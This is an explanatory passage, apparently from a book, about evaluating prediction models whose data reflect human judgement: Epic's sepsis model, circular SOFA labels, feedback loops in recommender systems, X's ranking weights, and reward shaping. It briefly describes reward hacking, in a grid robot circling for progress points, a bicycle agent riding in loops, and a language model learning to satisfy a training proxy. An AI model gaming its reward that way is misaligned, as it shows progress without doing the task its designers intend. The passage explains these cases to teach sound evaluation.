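In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from such traces. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The bills list the scans, drugs and tests each patient received on the first day, but no test results, blood pressures or doctors' notes. They trained a neural network on the bills and basic facts about the patient and the admission to predict who would die in hospital, who would return within 30 days and who would stay for a week or more.

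They measured its accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. If we pick at random one patient who died and one who survived, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk score to the one who died. A perfect model has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. The billing model reached 0.89 for death, 0.71 for readmission and 0.82 for long stays. A well-known model trained on full medical records had reached 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86.

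The comparison isn't exact, because the full-record model came from different patients at two hospitals. The billing model was also at a disadvantage, since a patient who arrived at 11.30 at night contributed only half an hour of data. But even an exact comparison could not show that full-record models rely on doctors' orders. Very ill patients have both alarming results and many orders, so two models could reach similar accuracy from different information. Age, type of insurance, route of admission and similar facts also gave the network most of its accuracy without any charges. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using the billing model's scores as a minimum that other models should beat before anyone claims that they can guide doctors. Testing whether a particular model depends on doctors' suspicions requires removing the data that reflect them and measuring its accuracy again.

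### The Epic sepsis model

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, did this for one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, built the model, which gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. One of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection.

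The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, Kamran and colleagues took the highest score the model had produced before a cutoff, and they tried three cutoffs, each earlier than the last. The first was discharge. The second was when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third was the first sign that a doctor had begun to act, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). The hospital's alert went off at a score of 6.

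| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from days when the patient already had sepsis, so it had to fall when those scores were excluded. Only the further drop from 0.62 to 0.47 bears on doctors' suspicion. In 84.8% of the septic stays, doctors had ordered at least one of the four tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Without the scores from after the first such order, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% of all patients. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.7 over the whole stay, but by about 1 before treatment.

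The type of order mattered too. The AUC fell to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues removed only the scores that followed a blood culture order, but it was 0.61 when they removed only those that followed an order for fluids. Doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect that sepsis is developing. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

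A shortage of data could also explain the drop, because an earlier cutoff leaves less data and any model does worse with less. The typical septic patient had 22 orders on record when treatment began and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore sorted these patients into five groups by how many orders they had at the start of treatment. In every group the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, but the gap was smaller in groups with more data, so a shortage of data probably explains part of the drop.

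They also built a comparison model that used no doctors' orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic facts and past visits. Its AUC was 0.60 before the criteria were met and 0.51 before treatment, a fall of 0.09. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 between the same two points. This suggests, very roughly, that 0.06 of the Epic model's loss came from its dependence on orders and the rest from having to predict earlier. Even the order-free model's inputs may have reflected some suspicion, since nursing scores can depend on a nurse's judgement.

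The 0.47 may also slightly understate how much information the Epic model had, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, long enough for about 260 scores, while septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, or about 15 scores. The percentages in the table imply that roughly a fifth of patients without sepsis set off an alert under all three rules, so the cuts seem to have shortened only the septic patients' records. A model that produced random numbers would fall below 0.5 in such a comparison. This makes little difference to a hospital, though, because doctors receive the false alerts throughout a patient's stay.

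### Version 2

In 2022 Epic released a new version, built from decision trees, that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC on scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When the model was right, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system.

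This is good evidence that a sepsis model can do more than copy doctors' orders. The model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of septic patients, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Removing scores that follow an order takes doctors' suspicion out of the features, but it can remain in the labels. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed would therefore count as not having it, and a correct alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. A model could do well on this test by predicting which patients doctors would eventually suspect of having an infection.

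Doctors at the four health systems could also see the alerts. If an alert led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, it helped create the label that made it count as correct, a problem that recommender systems have on a larger scale. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis didn't change after version 2 arrived, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors its scores. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other official definitions. They then repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. Counting only scores from before a culture or intravenous antibiotics didn't lower the AUC under Sepsis-3, but this restriction removed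 almost nothing, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates the illness from the first culture or antibiotic. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model's performance did not degrade significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which seems to conflict with the lactate figure. That figure may just reflect which patients were left in the analysis. A measure of the model's precision rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, as it would if sepsis was more common among those patients, and ranking patients who are all fairly ill is harder than telling the ill from the well. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop when they made the same cut, so version 2 probably depends less on doctors' orders than its predecessor did.

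How researchers count the scores can matter even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the general version 2, without local retraining, at three Boston-area hospitals. The usual method, which uses one maximum score per stay, gave an AUC of 0.86. For septic patients, that was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, a period nobody can identify in advance. When they instead checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. Wong and colleagues found higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.85, on a similar hourly question with a twelve-hour horizon, perhaps partly because their hospitals had retrained the model.

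The onset time recorded in a label may also be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that predicted that onset perfectly, but only four hours ahead, would alert these clinicians three hours after they would, on average, have started treatment.

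Researchers can divide patients by whether staff suspected sepsis, instead of dividing each patient's record by time. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, published in 2024, tests its models separately on septic patients who did and did not have a sepsis screen or blood culture ordered within 30 minutes of triage. A model can help most with patients who had no early order, although the labels will still miss anyone whose sepsis doctors never suspected.

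### Labels calculated from the inputs

Another circularity in Sepsis-3 comes from its measure of organ failure, the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. The liver grade depends only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver is failing. A level up to 1.2 gives a grade of 0, up to 1.9 gives 1, up to 5.9 gives 2, up to 11.9 gives 3, and anything higher gives 4. A model that receives bilirubin as an input and learns to predict the liver grade will only reproduce these thresholds. Bilirubin is then a *circular feature*, an input that people used to define the label.

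*False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) cites a review of 22 machine-learning studies of sepsis. All but one calculated their labels by fixed rules of this kind, and the datasets they used also contained the measurements in the rules. Hagmann and Riezler devised a test that can find such features even if the researcher doesn't know how the labels were produced.

The test uses *generalised additive models*, which predict the label by adding up a separate curve for each feature:

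predicted label = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

A computer fits the curves, which can take almost any shape, including the steps of the bilirubin rule. Since each feature has its own curve, a researcher can see what it contributes. (The models can also include curves for pairs of features.) For numerical labels, the measure of fit is

D² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

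so 0 means that the features are no help and 1 means that the model reproduces every label exactly.

The researcher first fits a model to every possible set of features, of which there are 31 if there are five features. The suspect set is the one whose model has the highest D², as long as that D² is close to 1. If several sets tie, the researcher picks the one with the simplest model. The researcher then fits a model to all the features together. If the curves for the features outside the suspect set are flat lines at zero, the suspect set is circular.

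The flat lines matter because they help distinguish features that define a label from features that only predict it very well. An ordinary strong predictor leaves some errors that other features can reduce. If a set of features reproduces the label exactly, no errors remain, and with enough data the curves for all other features shrink to zero.

Hagmann and Riezler first applied the test to patent searches, in which a program looks for earlier patents relevant to a new one. Their dataset had 425,065 pairs of patents, each graded from 0 to 3 for relevance. Its creators had given a 3 to patents on the same invention in another country, a 2 to patents an examiner had cited, a 1 to those the applicant had cited, and a 0 to the rest. The five features were these three facts and two measures of text similarity. The three facts alone gave a D² of 100%. The two similarity measures alone gave 62%,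 but their curves went completely flat once the three facts were in the model.

In data from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim, bilirubin alone explained 100% of the variation in the liver grade. Four other measurements explained 26% without it, and their curves flattened when it was added. The kidney grade was harder to fit because it depends on the worse of two measurements, blood creatinine and urine output. These two explained 95% of the variation, compared with 25% for the other features. The fit wasn't perfect because few patients had high creatinine but normal urine output, which left the computer little data to learn the creatinine thresholds from.

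The same test also works on a finished model whose workings are hidden. The researcher treats the model's predictions as the labels and fits the additive models to them. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network on 45 measurements, and it predicted the liver grade with 98.1% accuracy. Bilirubin alone reproduced 99% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the other curves were flat again, so the network had learned only the bilirubin rule.

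A patent-search network with the three defining facts among its inputs scored 100% on F1, a measure that combines the share of relevant patents a program finds with the share of its finds that are relevant. When Hagmann and Riezler set those three inputs to zero in the test data, its score fell to 0%. A network trained without them scored 75.9%. This second network is more useful to examiners, who can't give a search program citations they haven't made yet.

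The test can't feasibly cover every set of features, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature and 45 measurements would give about 35 trillion. Hagmann and Riezler tested only the five features that correlated most strongly with the network's predictions, so they would have missed a defining feature outside those five. The test also can't distinguish a definition from a law of nature. If a physical law fixed the outcome exactly, its variables would pass both steps too, so a researcher still has to find out where the labels came from. The test would not have caught the Epic model's dependence on antibiotics either, because a doctor's suspicion predicts sepsis without determining it.

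If the test includes only hours before the illness began, a defender of these sepsis models can fairly say that they forecast the label instead of reading it off. This morning's bilirubin is a sensible predictor of this evening's liver grade, but doesn't define it. However, *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, published in 2026, follows a common protocol that counts every hour from six hours before onset as positive, including any recorded hours after onset. In those later hours the defining measurements have already crossed their thresholds, so a model can get credit for reading the label off them.

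Hagmann and Riezler recommend that people who publish datasets disclose any rule behind the labels. Another remedy is to ask experts for the labels. In the Mannheim hospital, doctors recorded each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis. Their judgements agreed only weakly with Sepsis-3, with a score of 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the doctors' labels linked a higher concentration of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, with a greater risk of sepsis, although low platelets are the danger sign in the SOFA score. The model's results could therefore differ from the official definition, but they had less room to differ from the doctors' opinions, which the model was trained to reproduce.

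### When borrowed judgement is useful

Whether a model should use doctors' suspicions depends on who will use its predictions. A manager deciding how many nurses to put on tomorrow's shift needs to know how ill the patients are, even if the doctors already know. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend billing models for this kind of planning. Agniel and colleagues point out that a test ordered at four in the morning reflects a doctor's experience and intuition, which the record usually doesn't contain in any other form, so ignoring the timing would waste information. They also warn that a model built on one hospital's routines may not work at another.

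The same features can mislead the doctor who produced them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model that relies on the order may still report a high risk, and the doctor may then order more tests to find out why. The researchers also suggest comparing a model trained on doctors' actions with one trained only on scans. If the first rates a patient as low risk and the second rates them as high risk, either the scan model or the doctor has probably missed something, and someone should review the case.

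The most direct test of an alert is whether patients do better when doctors receive it. A study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system used in five American hospitals, looked at 6,877 septic patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between the patients.

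However, the study didn't randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that slow responses may have come from overstretched teams, whose patients might have done worse with or without an alert. Doctors' own suspicions could also skew the comparison, because a doctor who already thinks a patient has sepsis is likely to confirm the alert at once and may have been about to treat the patient anyway. Because the study compares flagged patients with other flagged patients, it can't show what would have happened without the system.

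A randomised trial can show whether sepsis alerts change care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies had measured the effects of alerts on real care. One of the three was a trial at a hospital in Thailand that randomised groups of patients. With the alerts, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. The alerts evidently made doctors faster, but they could have done so by detecting sepsis that the doctors had missed or by prompting them to act on something they already suspected.

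## Recommender systems tested on behaviour they shaped

A recommender system chooses which films, songs, products or posts to show each person. Its designers decide which reactions to record, such as clicks, ratings or minutes watched, and how much each one counts. People react to what the system shows them, and the designers use those reactions to train and test the next version. This is a *feedback loop*, because the system's outputs shape the data used to train or test it. Sepsis alerts can occasionally create such a loop, but in a recommender system most of the labels arise this way.

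### Two equally popular songs

Suppose a music service has two songs, A and B, and listeners click on each one 10% of the times they see it. The designers expect A to be the hit, so the service shows A 900 times and B 100 times. The log holds 90 clicks on A and 10 on B.

The team tests new models in the usual way, by setting aside part of the log and checking how often a model's recommendation matches what people clicked. A model that always recommends A matches 90% of the clicks, and one that always recommends B matches 10%. This large gap gives little support to the designers' belief that listeners prefer A, because the A model was almost certain to score higher whether or not they do. The B model could have scored higher only if B had received more than 90 clicks from its 100 displays, a click rate more than nine times A's. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, as it was for the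 dropout model with six measures of poverty.

If the service then gives every display to the song with more clicks, B disappears, and later logs can contain no evidence about it. If the service instead divides displays in proportion to clicks, A keeps its 90%. Now suppose B is the better song, with a click rate of 12%. B still disappears if the winner gets every display, but under the proportional rule its displays relative to A's grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, and it overtakes A after 13 rounds.

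### Correcting for what people saw

If the team knows how often the service showed each song, it can divide each count of clicks by the song's chance of being shown. That gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B, which is the right answer. Statisticians call the chance of being shown the *propensity*, and the general method *inverse propensity scoring*. It uses the old system's log to estimate how many clicks a new system would get:

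estimated click rate = (1/N) × Σ (q/p) × click

The sum runs over the N displays in the log. For each display, "click" is 1 if the person clicked and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the old system would show that item, and q is the probability that the new system would. For a system that always shows B, q is 1 for the displays of B and 0 for the others, so the estimate is (10 × 1/0.1)/1,000, or 10%. An item enters the log with probability p and the formula divides by p, so the old system's bias towards some items cancels out on average.

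They cancel only if the old system showed every item at least occasionally. If it never showed B, the log contains no showings of B to reweight, and the formula estimates a click rate of zero for a system that always shows B.

Rare displays cause a different problem. Suppose the service showed B once in every 1,000 displays on average. In about 90% of 1,000-display logs, nobody clicks on B and the estimate is 0%. In about 9%, one person clicks, the formula multiplies that click by 1,000 and divides by the 1,000 displays, and the estimate is 100%. The estimates average out at the true 10%, but a team with only one log couldn't rely on its estimate.

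The team also needs the right value of p. If it thinks the service showed B 20% of the time when the true figure was 10%, it will estimate B's popularity at half its true value. Many public datasets record clicks or ratings but not displays, which leaves p unknown. A log with 90 clicks on A and 10 on B could come from the service above, whose listeners have no preference, or from one that showed each song 500 times to listeners who much preferred A, clicking on it 18% of the time and on B 2% of the time.

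### Checking the usual test against random displays

Researchers often test new recommendation methods on public ratings from MovieLens, a film website. MovieLens makes its own recommendations by collaborative filtering, which means predicting a person's tastes from other people's past behaviour. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) argue in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that this data probably makes new collaborative filtering methods look better than they are. They did not measure the effect, which would require data on how people react to randomly chosen items. Companies rarely collect such data because random recommendations annoy their users.

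*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) used two datasets that include ratings of randomly chosen items. The larger came from Yahoo!, where 15,400 people had rated songs in the ordinary way and 5,400 of them had also each rated ten songs picked at random. The other came from a simulated online shop, where 290 people each rated 24 coats they had chosen themselves and 16 chosen at random. The researchers trained 104 models on the ordinary ratings, then ranked them twice, first by their scores on ordinary ratings held back from training and then by their scores on the ratings of randomly chosen items.

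They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.62 for the songs and 0.20 for the coats. This means the ordinary and random tests rank a pair of models in the same order about 81% of the time for songs and 60% for coats, compared with 50% by chance. The coats are weaker evidence about feedback loops, though, because shoppers, not a recommender, chose which coats to rate in the ordinary sample.

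A few very popular items caused much of the disagreement between the two tests. On the Yahoo! data, one model scored higher than another on the ordinary test (0.270 to 0.266) but lower on the random one (0.169 to 0.172). The scores measure how close to the top of each person's list a model puts the items that person rated highly. The first model was far better on five songs that accounted for 8% of the ratings, and worse on the other 995. The score gaps are statistically significant but tiny, so choosing the wrong one of these two models would have done little harm.

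The same thing happened with the MovieLens ratings, where one model beat another only because of four films with 1% of the ratings. Jadidinejad and colleagues write that any reasonable evaluation should prefer the model that does better on the other 99%. This seems hasty, because people may really love those four films, and a model should then get credit for recommending them to the right users. MovieLens has no random sample that could show whether they do.

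Inverse propensity scoring raised τ only from 0.62 to 0.64 for songs and from 0.20 to 0.23 for coats, and neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers had no record of how likely each item was to be shown, so they estimated this from its number of ratings. That method assumes the service showed a song often if it has many ratings, but it may have many ratings because people liked it.

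The paper's method divides the items into a popular group and a less popular one, scores each model within each group, and averages the two scores, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. This raised τ to 0.71 for songs and 0.28 for coats. Leaving out the five most popular items gave even higher values, 0.72 and 0.51. But when only the top five places on each person's list were counted, leaving out the popular songs lowered τ from 0.60 to 0.41. Most people look only at the top of a list, so leaving out the most popular items is not a safe general remedy.

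### What the loop does to people's choices

The loop can also change what people do. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one based on how appealing it looked and how high it ranked on a recommended list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the top item to be picked over it. They compared four common types of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one based on users' actual tastes.

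Recommenders trained only once made similar users' choices slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the effect soon faded. With recommenders retrained every round, the choices kept converging well beyond the ideal level, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they picked. The users who enjoyed their items least were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

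The simulated users already knew roughly 98% of how much they would enjoy an item. They therefore had little to learn from a recommender, but its ranking could still draw them away from what they wanted. People who have never heard of most of the songs on a service may have much more to gain from recommendations. The comparison between training once and retraining is more convincing because both cases used the same kind of user.

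Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested a similar loop on real listeners in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). More than 12,000 people visited a website where they could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Salganik and Watts then reversed the counts for some of the later visitors, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and let new downloads add to the reversed counts.

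For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking did not hold for the market as a whole. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's popularity and its appeal, and visitors downloaded fewer songs in total. A service that measured only each song's share of downloads would have concluded that its invented ranking was largely right. It would have missed the fall in total downloads, which was a better sign of a problem.

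*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number choose what is best, and their choices give later people a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead. Song B rose slowly in a similar way under the proportional rule. Both recoveries require the better option to stay visible. Every song in the music market remained on the page, but a social media feed may never show a low-ranked post to anyone.

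### Weights as beliefs about value

So far, a click has counted as a sign that somebody liked the item. This is a belief too, and most large platforms hold a more complicated version of it. Twitter, now called X, scores each post by predicting how likely the user is to react to it in various ways, and adding up the predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights w. When Twitter published its code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Social Media Today. A reply that the post's author then reacted to had a weight of 75, as much as 150 likes. Watching at least half of a video had a weight of 0.005.

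A model might predict that a post that starts a quarrel has a 5% chance of a like from the user, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a reply that the author reacts to. With the designers' weights for these three reactions, the post scores 0.31. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 0.04% chance of a reply that the author reacts to scores 0.16. The quarrelsome post therefore ranks above the photo, although users are four times as likely to like the photo. If the designers had given a like a weight of 2, the photo would have ranked higher, by 0.46 to 0.39, with the same predictions. More accurate predictions would not show which ranking was better for users.

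Weights like these have some justification. A reply takes more effort than a like and may be better evidence of what a person cares about. Twitter's formula also gave a large negative weight to reactions such as "not interested in this tweet", and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* argues that this is good because it lets people improve their own feeds. A company can also tune its weights by testing which ones bring users back, but this assumes that people come back to what they value.

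The simplest way to check such beliefs is to ask users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its weights, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets through each user's browser: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and reported whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

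Readers rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a very small difference, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

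The audit's results could contradict the predictions of the people who ran it, and on one point they did. Milli and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that the ranked tweets would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that companies select rankings that bring people back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Asking people what they want is also a choice of measure, and it has side effects. When the researchers reordered each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's own answers, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of the available tweets, so a larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed.

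### X's 2026 code

X published new code for its recommender system in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes the company's statement that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the older system had hundreds of such features. A large neural network based on Grok, xAI's language model, now learns which patterns in each user's history of likes, replies and shares predict the next one.

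This closes one route by which designers' beliefs can enter the system, but others remain open. The history the network uses consists of reactions to posts that earlier versions selected, so a preference that programmers have deleted from the code may remain in the data. xAI's *x algorithm* states that the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted reactions. By helloai's count, the version released in May predicted 19 reactions, four of them negative.

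That version did not include the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X published them on 13 August, and that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it. The weights have changed several times since then. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release with Claude's help, lists the changes to the "not interested" weight in a thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. It went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 after 24 November.

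The first two changes were each an increase of exactly 10%. Users' dislike of unwanted posts is unlikely to have grown by exactly 10% twice, so it looks like somebody chose these amounts by hand. X may well have tested each increase on users, but somebody still had to decide what would count as a good result.

At least one of the old beliefs seems to have survived the rewrite. In 2023 a reply had the weight of 27 likes. By Mick's figures, a reply between two people who follow each other now has the weight of about 28. The two kinds of reply are defined slightly differently, so the match may be partly luck.

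Hand-written rules also remain. X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and says it ignores predicted replies when ranking them. Mick could not confirm that this rule is already in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. Another rule, built but switched off, would cut the score of some strangers' posts by 70% if they get more than seven reposts per 100 likes. The designers evidently do not think every reply or repost shows that somebody valued the post. Once a reaction raises a post's score, people learn to provoke it, much as a language model can learn to satisfy a proxy used in its training.

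Outsiders can now read the weights, but they cannot easily tell what the predictions depend on. With a hand-made feature, a critic could at least find the line of code and object to it. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said that the January release did little to help anyone understand how X works. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that Grok's role in deciding which posts get priority is unclear.

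### What live tests leave open

Instead of relying on old logs, a platform's engineers can run a live randomised test, or *A/B test*, in which chance decides which users get the new system and which keep the old one. The engineers then see how users react to each system's own recommendations. If the music service showed song A to one random group of listeners and song B to another, about 10% of each group would click, and the designers would learn that A was no better. If B's true click rate were 12%, a test with about 3,800 listeners in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a large service can easily find that many.

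This breaks the loop between displays and clicks, and it is a far more severe test than matching the log. It is also needed because scores on old logs did not reliably predict the results of live tests in earlier studies cited by Jadidinejad and colleagues.

However, a company that runs randomised tests still has to decide what to measure. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's own randomised tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. This is good evidence that the ranking increases time spent, but much weaker evidence that users value what they see, because a system built to attract reactions would probably hold people's attention whether or not they valued it. In the audit, users' stated preferences favoured the ranked feed only slightly overall, and favoured the chronological feed for political tweets.

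Defenders of time spent as a measure can point out that people are free to leave, and that they may say they want what they would like to be seen wanting. Across all tweets, the two measures favoured the same feed, though only narrowly. But their results differed for political tweets, and a company that measured only time spent would not discover this. It would have to ask a random sample of users in both groups what they thought of their feeds, and decide before the test what to do if the answers conflicted with the time spent.

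Effects that reach both groups are harder to detect. Milli and colleagues note that people may learn to write the kind of post that the ranking rewards, and those posts also appear in chronological feeds. Users also tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so even a chronological feed partly reflects past rankings. The researchers discuss a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. That result counts against the strongest claims about how feeds affect readers. But all the users in that experiment saw posts by people writing for the same platforms, so it could not detect any effect that the ranking has by changing what people write.

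## Reward terms and learned reward models

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that raise its reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its *policy*. Designers usually build the reward by adding up several *reward terms*, such as 50 points for reaching a goal and a small penalty for each collision on the way. The weights on these terms decide what the system learns to do, much as the weights in a recommender's formula decide which posts people see.

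The simplest reward function rewards only the result. But a robot that starts by moving at random may never reach the goal, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add terms that reward behaviour they expect to lead to the goal, which is called *reward shaping*. For example, a term that rewards progress reflects the designers' belief that a robot solves the task by getting steadily closer to the goal.

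Suppose a robot moves one square at a time on a grid, and the goal is six squares north and four squares east. It gets 50 points for arriving and 1 point for each step that brings it closer, and loses nothing for steps away. If it walks directly to the goal, it earns 10 + 50 = 60 points. But it can also walk two steps north, two east, two south and two west. The first four steps bring it closer and the last four return it to the start, so each lap earns 4 points. After 16 laps it has 64 points, and it can keep circling forever.

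The designers would see the reward rise during training, just as they would if the robot were learning to reach the goal. A rising reward is likely whether or not their belief about progress is right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It shows only that the robot is doing what the terms reward. In a 1998 case, researchers rewarded a system for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop.

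### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to take away a point for each step in the wrong direction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule behind this repair. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state looks. When the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

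F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ, a number up to 1, sets how much value a point loses for each step of delay. If the robot's potential is minus its distance from the goal and γ is 1, a step closer earns 1 point and a step away loses 1 point, so a lap earns 4 − 4 = 0.

Any other loop also earns zero. If we add up the extra rewards along a path of T steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

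total extra reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

With γ = 1, every route to the goal earns 0 − (−10) = 10 extra points, however much the robot wanders first. With γ = 0.99, a first lap earns 0.77 points, but circling forever can never earn more than 10 in total, which is what the robot gets for walking straight to the goal. In the long run every policy gets the same 10 points, so only the other reward terms can make one policy better than another. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive number, can make the wrong policy come out best in some environments.

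This kind of shaping still speeds up learning, because the robot gets useful feedback from its first step. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that for several common learning methods, a learner that receives the extra reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't but starts with estimates of future reward based on the potentials. The designers' belief acts as a first guess, which experience can correct. If a wall blocks the direct route, the guess slows the robot down, but the best policy is still to go around the wall. Expert recommendations about survey variables worked similarly when researchers used them as scores instead of deleting the variables that experts hadn't recommended.

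But the proof only covers which policy is best, not which one a robot will find in limited training time. It also doesn't protect against mistakes in the other reward terms.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

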